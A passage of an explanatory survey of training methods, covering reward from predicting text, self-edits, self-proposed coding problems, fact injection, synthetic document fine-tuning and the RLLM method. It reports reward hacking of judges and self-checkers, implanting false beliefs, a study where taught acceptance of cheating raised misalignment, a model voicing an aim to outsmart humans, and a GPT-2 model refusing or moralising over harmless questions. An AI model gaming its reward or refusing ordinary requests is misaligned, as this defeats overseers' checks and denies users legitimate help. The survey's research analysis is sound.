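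Dong and colleagues also trained the starting model to predict the same text in the ordinary way. This lowered its accuracy on a separate set of questions with checkable answers from 51.2% to 10.7%, while RPT raised it to 56.3%. Direct prediction evidently damaged the way the model had learned to reason, which is a reason to be cautious about imitation. But comparing RPT with a model that has lost most of its ability doesn't show how good RPT is. Dong and colleagues also claim a lead of about 22 points on MMLU-Pro over a model with 32 billion parameters, but their table gives about 15, and the larger model had to answer without reasoning.

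The comparison for RLP is fairer, because ordinary text prediction did not damage the comparison model as badly. RLP scored 31.7% in mathematics, against 30.8% for the comparison model, and 39.7% in science, against 32.0%. RLP uses much more compute per token, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran a test with equal compute. Ordinary prediction then used 35 times as much text but averaged 38.0%, compared with 43.4% for RLP.

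RLP's training signal is badly suited to teaching facts, so a gain on science tests may not reflect new knowledge. The update changes only the probabilities of the model's own thoughts, and the text affects the update only through one number per thought. If the model has never learned when a treaty was signed, it will rarely write the right date in a thought, so the reward can rarely reinforce it. In these experiments, the software also rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document.

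Results with a larger model, Nemotron Nano 12B, also suggest that RLP mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP to another 250 million. The resulting model scored 78.8% on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary version, trained on 20 trillion tokens, scored 54.1%. The model can hardly have learned the answers to a quarter of the questions from so little text. It more likely learned to reason out answers or to present them properly.

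Both versions then went through the same SFT and RL with checked answers. The ordinary version's MMLU score rose to 73.6%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe RLP's gains as compounding, but its lead across all the tests shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. On the science tests, the ordinary version averaged slightly higher over four sampled answers (66.9% against 64.8%).

RLPT shows a similar pattern. It left a small Llama model's MMLU score unchanged at 59.4% but raised its score on GPQA, the graduate science test, from 16.7% to 28.3%. The model started below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so it may have been failing to give a usable answer to many questions. The gain in competition mathematics is harder to explain this way. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 20.6% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% it reached after RL with checked answers. But the training data included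 selected mathematics questions and answers, so this gain may not come from raw web text.

Most of these models are from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models also improved in earlier experiments with random rewards. The main comparisons in the three papers don't include random rewards, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding a match with the text.

### Reward without good reasoning

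RPT's program is hard to fool because it compares strings, but it checks only the prediction. A model that has memorised the passage can predict "10:15" after any reasoning, even wrong reasoning. Similarly, in RLP, the thought "the next word is probably 10:15" could earn as much reward as the addition, because it also makes the token more probable. Such shortcuts are less useful when predicting the hidden token requires a calculation or an inference, provided the model has not seen the text before.

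RLPT's judge may be easier to exploit. Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to write assurances that its evaluator accepted, and a model trained with RLPT could learn to write vague sentences that the judge accepts as matches. The judge is instructed to accept only sentences with exactly the same meaning, but it may make mistakes.

None of the methods needs people to label the text, although people wrote it and researchers chose and filtered it. RLPT needs SFT on instructions before RL begins, because a purely pretrained model may not follow the request to reason and mark its prediction. RPT started from a model that had already learned to reason. Hatamizadeh and colleagues object that this leaves open whether RPT would help a model without that preparation. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP and with RPT on the same amount of text, RLP averaged 43.4% and RPT averaged 41.7%.

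### Rewarding a model for the training text it writes

None of these three methods trains the model to imitate the text directly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation and reward in a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes new text about it, called a self-edit. SEAL then trains a copy of the model on the self-edit with SFT. The copy answers questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt, and the self-edit earns a reward if the answers have improved.

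The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and answers written by people. The model was prompted to list implications of each passage. For example, if a town's only bridge closed in 1931, one implication would be that nobody could cross the river there by bridge in 1932.

In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software trained a temporary copy of the model on each self-edit, tested it on the questions, and repeated this with three random seeds. For each passage, it kept the self-edit with the best average score. It then ran SFT on the 50 selected self-edits so that the model would be more likely to write similar ones. This is rejection sampling, which Zweiger and colleagues chose because GRPO and PPO were unstable in this setting.

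After two rounds, they tested the method on 200 new passages with 974 questions:

| Text used for SFT | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

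Training the model to imitate the passage alone barely helped it answer the questions. With one passage at a time, also imitating implications the model wrote before reward training added 6.2 points, and rewarding it for writing better ones added another 7.3. With 200 passages together, the reward added only 2.8 points. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is about seven questions, which could easily be chance.

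RL led to more detailed self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues found that prompting for longer self-edits also helped, but RL still added a similar gain on top. The model therefore learned something from RL beyond writing more.

The questions are worded differently from the training text, so the copy must do more than recite it. However, most SQuAD questions ask for details stated in the passage and don't test whether the model can apply a concept to new cases. For a passage about the invented word "dorrick", one question might ask for the definition and another whether Mara can get her keys back. A reward based on the second question would favour self-edits that explain what follows from the definition. What the model learns through SEAL therefore depends heavily on who chooses the questions and how they choose them.

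SEAL as tested was not unsupervised RL, because people supplied the questions and the reward relied on SQuAD's reference answers, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Zweiger and colleagues propose having the model write its own questions and answers only as a possible extension, although He and colleagues describe SEAL as already doing this and list it among unsupervised methods. With that extension, the model would write both its training text and its test, so it could hack its reward by asking easier questions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that people also supplied the template that asks for implications, and instead tells the model to write its own templates.

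SEAL can also reward choices about how to train. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to solve visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Its self-edits selected the learning rate and ways of varying the examples, such as rotating or reflecting them. After RL, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test used eight puzzles that Zweiger and colleagues had chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings.

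The method needs a lot of compute, since each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test. A round with 50 passages requires 750 such runs, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The model's accuracy on earlier passages also gradually fell when Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another.

### Problems that a program can check

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Solving an integral can be difficult, for example, but a program can test a proposed solution numerically at a few points. A model still needs problems to solve. The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), introduced in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses one language model both to propose coding problems and to solve them.

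Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. The model might propose a program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts it, with the input [3, 1, 3]. Running the program in Python gives the output [1, 3]. From this, AZR can create three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Here [1, 3] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 3], so Python runs the program on the proposed input and compares the outputs.
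- In induction, it sees a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program. Python tests the program on further pairs that the model has not seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers will fail.

Before accepting a proposed problem, the software checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The model then tries to solve the problem several times. A correct solution earns 1, a wrong but properly formatted one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. If $\bar{s}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

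$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives no reward for problems that the model always or never solves. It gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the model can still solve, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues say that problems of moderate difficulty get the highest reward. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times.

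AZR began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, it raised the average score over coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, averaged 48.6%. Although AZR trained only on code, its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points and its coding score by 5.0.

The model therefore learned something that applied beyond its practice problems. It may have learned a new way of reasoning, or begun to use step-by-step reasoning it had already learned in pretraining. The gain was smaller outside the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 3.2 points with AZR and by 4.5 with RL on human-written problems.

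AZR averaged 46.8% when it started from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Without the proposer's reward, the model still wrote problems but was not trained to write them, and the average fell to 45.4%. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3%. Practising several kinds of task therefore mattered more than learning which problems to propose.

Python checks the solver's answers, so the solver has little room to cheat, but the proposer has more. It could write a program that scrambles its input through many steps and returns whether the result is odd or even. A solver that only guessed would be right about half the time, so the proposer would keep earning a reward of about 0.5 for a problem that teaches nothing useful. Requiring the program to return the same output twice does not prevent this. The curiosity-driven agent that watches random static has the same problem. AZR prompts the proposer to write problems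 that differ from earlier ones, which gives some protection against repetition.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues use "zero data" to describe only the problems in AZR's RL stage. The starting model had learned programming from pretraining on human text and code. The researchers also chose Python, defined the three kinds of task, and wrote the prompts and reward formulas. They recommend human oversight because the Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including, in one case, a stated aim of outsmarting machines and less intelligent humans.

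### Letting the model do the checking

For many tasks, no program can check the answers. If checking is easier than solving, a model might be able to judge solutions that it could not reliably find. He et al. tested this with Countdown puzzles, which resemble the card game 24 but have varying targets. Finding 3 × 7 + 8 for a target of 29 may take several tries, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition.

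They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it again to judge whether the solution was correct, and used its verdict to set the reward. In this version, they used a program's exact scores only to measure how well the training worked. He and colleagues count self-verification as an external reward because it relies on solutions being easy to check, even though the model itself gives the verdict.

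Both models ended with higher accuracy than models trained on a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts agreed with the program less often, which He and colleagues attribute to the model trying to exploit its own checker. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions rose throughout.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts. The version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Self-verification therefore needs a carefully written prompt or earlier training that often depends on human examples.

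Rentschler and Roberts used nearly the same reward on school word problems, where accuracy eventually collapsed. One explanation for the difference is that a Countdown solution contains everything needed to check it. To judge a solution to a word problem, the model also has to decide whether the equations fit the story, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Another is that the Countdown training may have been too short for the model to learn to fool its checker. A longer Countdown run could help separate these explanations, as could letting the model add persuasive text to its Countdown solutions.

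## Supervised fine-tuning on repeated descriptions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a description needs no checker, because the text is the target. The loss falls as the model predicts the wording better, whether or not it can use the information. When Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL, for instance, training on a passage alone raised accuracy on questions about it by less than one percentage point.

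Suppose a model is trained on the invented fact that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Real metals melt when heated, so before training the model might give "cooled" a probability of only 1% after the words "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when". If a few training steps raise this to 99%, more copies of the sentence can hardly lower the loss further. But the model may have learned only which words follow which, as with the definition of a dorrick.

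Suppose the training data also contains the sentence "To turn a bar of Zorvathine into liquid, put it in the freezer". A model that has only memorised the first sentence will predict "freezer" badly. Linking the name itself with melting in the cold improves both predictions, so training on both sentences favours that link more than training on either one alone. The model could still memorise the two sentences separately, so we need an experiment to find out which happens.

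### Writing invented facts into a model

The Zorvathine fact comes from *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of teaching such facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Repeated-statement training used the same statement repeatedly in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 different examples per fact: rewordings, questions with answers, short scenarios showing a consequence of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge.

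The researchers then asked five kinds of question that had not appeared in training:

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could you liquefy a solid bar of it? | Chill it to under −10 °C |
| Composition | Could you store liquid nitrogen in a Zorvathine flask? | No, because the flask would melt |
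| Counterfactual | How does it respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

Another language model graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the relevant fact. For example, answering the liquid nitrogen question with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model states the relevant fact without using it to answer the question.

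Lenient accuracy was 26–28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after repeated-statement training, but only 3–4 points higher after varied-example training. The results were similar for both model sizes, and for the smaller model they were similar whether the researchers updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Varied examples also gave higher strict accuracy on the application, composition and counterfactual questions. A small gap alone would be weak evidence of learning, since a model that knew nothing would have no gap either.

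When O'Neill and colleagues extended repeated-statement training from 24 steps to 192, the model still did well on recall and paraphrase questions but did not consistently improve on the other questions.

To check whether the varied examples helped just because they included consequences similar to those in the test, the researchers trained the model on 24 examples that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. The model could therefore apply a fact after training on enough different wordings of it, even if no example showed the fact being applied. It had already learned what melting is and how cold liquid nitrogen is, so it mainly had to connect a new name with this knowledge.

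### The reversal curse

Every question in the Zorvathine example names the metal. A harder question would be "Which metal melts when cooled below −10 °C?" An earlier experiment suggests that a model could get this wrong even after training on many rewordings.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence descriptions of them. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for others. When the description came first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. Accuracy was close to zero for both groups when the order was reversed. The model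 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

The data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, but these didn't help because they all kept the name and the description in the original order. Training changed what the model predicts after "Daphne Barrington", while a question about the film's director requires it to predict the name after the description. The data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, to see whether the model would learn that such sentences can be reversed, but it did not apply this to the facts that appeared in only one order.

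A model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the model's reasoning was not at fault. The problem also seems to affect facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

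One remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and titles intact, as in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The backwards version of the example would be "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". The model then has to predict the name after seeing the film's title, and does far better on reversed questions. The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none.

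### Which kinds of variation help

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the effects of different kinds of variation. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they tested the models with questions about the other half, who had appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

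| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With one fixed biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly, along with the answers about the first half of the people. But it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A larger model that saw each person 1,350 times did no better. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biography. The model got 33% of those right.

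Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They gave the model a biography and tried to read the person's employer from its activations at different points in the text. When the training data contained one fixed biography per person, the probe was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, as if the rule were "someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". This rule predicts the training text perfectly but doesn't help when a question contains only the person's name. When the training data contained five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

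Shuffling works because the employer then sometimes comes before the university and sometimes after, so the name is the only clue that is always available. Repeating the full name in every sentence instead of writing "she" also helped. With one biography per person, it raised the probe's accuracy on the employer at the earlier points in the text from 1–2% to over 50%. Rewording prevents the model from relying on a particular phrase. But after shuffling, the name still comes before the fact within each sentence. According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found the reversal curse in models trained on varied data too.

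So variation helps when it makes the unwanted clues unreliable but preserves the intended one. For the invented word "dorrick", the training text would need to use the word in different sentences and situations, so that the model cannot rely on one phrase. Some sentences would also need to begin with the description, such as "A container that opens only from the inside is a dorrick".

The timing of the questions also mattered in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Fine-tuning on questions after the original training did not help if the biographies had not varied, but when they mixed the questions into the original training, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. When only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy improved for the others too. The model had evidently learned a general way of storing facts about people that it also used for those with a single biography.

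### Working out the consequences before training

If models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, a developer can have a model write out the reversed facts and then train on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in its prompt and through fine-tuning, scoring it on multiple-choice questions.

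On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model was nearly always right when the training sentences were in its prompt. After fine-tuning on those sentences, its accuracy was near zero, worse than guessing. It always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, but the correct names had come only at the beginning. The model had learned which names tend to complete a sentence and ignored the description.

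The researchers then prompted a language model to write out what follows from the training data. For example, it could infer from "trillips are taller than zax" that zax are shorter than trillips. A second prompt gave the model the whole dataset and asked for conclusions that link one document with others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences brought accuracy on the celebrities close to that of the prompted model.

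The inferences add nothing that did not already follow from the data, but Lampinen and colleagues explain that the extra computation makes the information easier to access. The original sentence implies "Zax are shorter than trillips", but training on the original adjusts only the prediction of its own words. Writing out the inference gives the model a new sequence to predict. SEAL uses the same idea and adds a reward for writing useful implications.

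The hardest test used a hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. Some questions required a two-step inference, such as concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Adding inferences to the training data improved the model's answers to these questions and to reversed questions, often making them better than when the model had the data in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversed questions in this test, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy pointed to the same answer.

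One part of this test comes close to measuring whether the model had a concept. For some categories, the training data gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else, as someone told only that a grebe is a bird could conclude that it has feathers. This was difficult for the model, and having the data in its prompt barely helped. The nonsense words may have made the task harder, and the researchers tested only one model. Still, adding inferences seems to work better for facts that the text already connects than for new members of a category.

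### How deeply implanted beliefs hold

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses much more varied descriptions. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that all treat some claim as true, and a developer trains another model to predict them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

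The researchers tested whether the model used these claims in tasks that didn't mention them. They might ask it to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model usually acted on the false claims, but not on obviously absurd ones.

To measure the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Models trained on less varied documents answered direct questions about the claim almost as well, but did much worse on the indirect tests, which required them to use it. O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern with 24 examples.

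For plausible claims, 2,000 different documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 when the number of training steps was fixed. For one implausible claim, the rate of belief was 80% with the larger set and 50% with the smaller one. A claim's probability under the original model was also a good predictor of how well SDF would work.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep the beliefs when challenged. They told it that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, but the model often abandoned beliefs that came only from a prompt. More reasoning before each answer made no consistent difference. However, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but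 identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes on smaller models to find any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes found most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three out of five about earlier events. Even when a probe separates a claim from true statements, this does not show that the model disbelieves the claim. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected this difference.

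The model could also be playing along with the documents. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend a claim was true. It gave the expected answers to direct questions but, unlike the model trained with SDF, did badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. This is evidence that the SDF-trained model was not simply pretending. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that SDF does not avoid the general problem of determining what a model believes. The model may still be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts, and researchers have to check for this in the same ways as for a model without fine-tuning.

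*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a version of SDF that trains a model on documents with the corresponding fact in the system prompt, so that the model should later believe whatever facts appear there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs held up less well under repeated challenges than those from ordinary SDF. The comparison with ordinary SDF was uneven, because the new method used 200 to 500 documents per fact and ordinary SDF used 10,000.

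A belief should also affect what someone learns from later experience. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this by using SDF to train Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model expressed this view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. RL on coding problems with faulty tests then taught the model to cheat.

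Models that learn to cheat in this way can become more willing to do other harmful things, such as blackmail. Telling the model during RL that cheating is acceptable prevents most of this, but models that had already learned this belief from the documents became more misaligned than models trained without them. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents. SDF had already raised the score on one test before RL began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

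In a control experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions. After the model learned to cheat, it did adopt those positions. They conclude that SDF can create a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, in this case between cheating and bad behaviour. If so, it should be easier to teach a model a new concept than to correct one it already has. One could not tell the difference from the model's answers, because they looked equally convincing in both experiments.

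### Forgetting and hallucination

To test whether the 4-billion-parameter model forgets earlier facts as it learns new ones, O'Neill and colleagues taught it 20 facts one after another and then asked about the first 19. Under strict grading, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. Results were similar for a second set of invented facts, at 2.9% and 36.8%.

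To find out whether the training of the old fact or of the new ones made the difference, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the method separately for each part. The table shows the model's accuracy on the original fact:

| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original fact as a repeated statement** | 9.0% | 47.8% |
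| **Original fact as varied examples** | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Only the training of the later facts had a clear effect. So varied examples help the model use a new fact and do less damage to old ones, but they don't protect the new fact from later training.

Part of the damage is that the model answers with the wrong fact. After repeated-statement training on all 20 facts, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases across three training runs. In these cases, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. It had apparently learned to answer this sort of question with a recent statement.

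The old facts also left traces in the model. For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a sentence that stated it, on a scale where 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value just after the model learned the fact. For example, if training raised the log-probability from −40 to −10 and it later fell to −19.3, the score would be 20.7/30, or 0.69. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question, the median score was 0.69. This suggests that the model often retained facts it could no longer recall. But the researchers did not show that the answers could be recovered, and training on many strange claims may have raised the scores by making any similar claim more probable.

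There are two other reasons for caution about the 46%. Repeated statements changed the weights more than the same number of varied examples did, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from making smaller changes. Teaching the model 20 facts with varied examples also weakened its general abilities. Its score on 100 questions, mostly standard mathematics and knowledge questions, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

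Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied how fine-tuning can damage factual knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. By "hallucination" they mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it could already answer. Accuracy on the test questions rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall in this way when the training data contained only known facts.

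The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had names like "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. If the model had run short of capacity in general, or had learned to answer without knowing, it would have forgotten in both cases.

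If the goal is only to teach a format, a developer can train just the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model then learned the format and almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. To teach new facts as well, Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

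The teacher is a copy of the model saved after it learned the question format but before it learned the new facts. Like the KL penalty in RL, the extra term discourages the model from changing its predictions more than necessary. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. Restricting changes to the weights worked much less well. O'Neill and colleagues also gained little from reducing the overlap between the weight changes for successive facts, although this overlap was already very small.

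O'Neill and colleagues also used a teacher, but to supply the new fact. Their teacher was a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions without the fact in its own prompt. In the off-policy version, the student trained on answers that the teacher had written. In the on-policy version, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave its probabilities for each next token. The on-policy version resembles RL because the student trains on its own output, but the student receives a full set of target probabilities at each token instead of a score for the answer.

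After training on 20 facts, the student answered 13% of questions about earlier facts correctly with off-policy training and 27% or 31% with on-policy training, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Training on its own answers helped the model keep what it had learned, but SFT on varied examples did better, at 46%. This comparison mixes the effect of the method with the source of the training data, because Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the SFT examples, while the distillation teacher was the small Qwen model itself, already changed by all the facts it had learned before.

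## Teaching a model what an aligned AI is by describing it

Developers also use descriptions to teach a model how to behave. These might be articles about an AI that admits its mistakes, or stories about one that lets people shut it down. Developers want the model to be aligned, meaning that it acts on the values they intend, even in situations they did not foresee. This is harder than teaching a fact about an invented metal, because the model has to apply the description to itself and act on it even when another action looks more attractive.

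### Five sentences about a dog

Miguel de Guzman, an independent researcher, proposed Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM) in a forum post in December 2023. He wanted a method that 10,000 researchers could easily replicate. *The Urgency That Shaped the Method*, a later page on his website, repeats this aim. By "morphology" he means a pattern in how words are used, and each RLLM dataset repeats one pattern many times. He gives five example sentences, including "The dog is energetic, furry, loyal, playful, and friendly." He claims that a model trained on such sentences learns the pattern rather than memorising the words.

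The next-token loss does not support this claim. In three of the five sentences, a different adjective ("energetic", "affectionate" or "friendly") comes right after "dog is". A model that uses only the words "dog is" can do no better than give each adjective a probability of one third, for an average loss of ln 3, or 1.10. But the sentence with "friendly" begins with "This", and the other two begin with "The". A model that also uses the first word can give "friendly" a probability of 1 after "This dog is" and the other two adjectives a probability of one half each after "The dog is", which lowers the average loss to 0.46.

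Later in the sentence, memorising helps even more. After "The dog is energetic", a model that has memorised the sentences predicts "furry" with certainty. The five sentences contain 15 different adjectives, so a model that has learned only to list them without repeating any gives "furry" a probability of 1/14, for a loss of 2.64. Enough training therefore pushes the model towards memorising the words. De Guzman says that the learning rate, batch size and number of passes must suit the dataset to avoid overfitting, so whether the model learns the pattern depends on stopping training in time.

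Even if training stops in time, the model could learn several patterns. "Dog" is the second word of every sentence, and the loss rewards learning this just as it rewards learning what dogs are like. None of the sentences mention cats or wolves, so the model can't learn from them how to tell dogs from other furry, playful animals. That ability would have to come from pretraining.

De Guzman calls RLLM an unsupervised approach to RL. In a version with ten datasets, he writes the procedure as

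$$Y_{\text{final}} = C_{10}(C_9(\dots C_2(C_1(Y, X_1), X_2) \dots, X_9), X_{10})$$

where $Y$ is the pretrained model and $X_1$ to $X_{10}$ are the datasets. Each $C_i$ is a "compression" step, which is an ordinary fine-tuning run that starts from the result of the previous one. The model does not generate any rollouts during training and nothing scores its outputs, so RLLM is SFT on several datasets in sequence. It is not entirely unsupervised either. Many of the datasets consist of questions with the kind of answer de Guzman wanted, which ChatGPT wrote to his instructions. In the earlier two-by-two table these belong under SFT on answers, and only the stories resemble text prediction on descriptions.

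### What GPT-2 XL learned

De Guzman first applied RLLM to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. He trained it on 24 datasets in sequence, using each sample once. The five datasets he lists have 478 to 517 samples each, which at his batch size comes to about 16 updates per dataset. An early dataset contains stories about an AI that comes to terms with its darker side, an idea he took from the psychologist Carl Jung. Later datasets contain questions and answers with a character called Aligned AI.

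He then asked the model to teach him how to make someone overdose on coffee. In the replies he published, the trained model refused, although neither "coffee" nor "overdose" appeared in the 24 datasets. The original model sometimes agreed to help.

The model treated harmless questions in much the same way as the requests it refused, so the refusals do not necessarily show that it recognised a new kind of harmful request. When de Guzman asked for the basic steps of photosynthesis, the model began by declaring its commitment to ethical and safe conversation, then warned that the sun's energy must be managed responsibly. Eleven of its 12 published answers to general questions open with a similar declaration. De Guzman concedes that the model had overfitted and treated every question as potentially harmful, but notes that its answers did cover different topics.

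The coffee result is weak evidence that the model had a concept of harm, because a model that treats every question as harmful would also refuse new harmful requests. A better test would pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a question about how much coffee is safe to drink.

Much larger models can overlearn a pattern in the same way. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification all the time, even for the question "What is 1+1?" The researchers suggest that when too many examples have the form "in situation X, do Y", the model can lower its loss by learning to always do Y.

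### Resistance to jailbreaks

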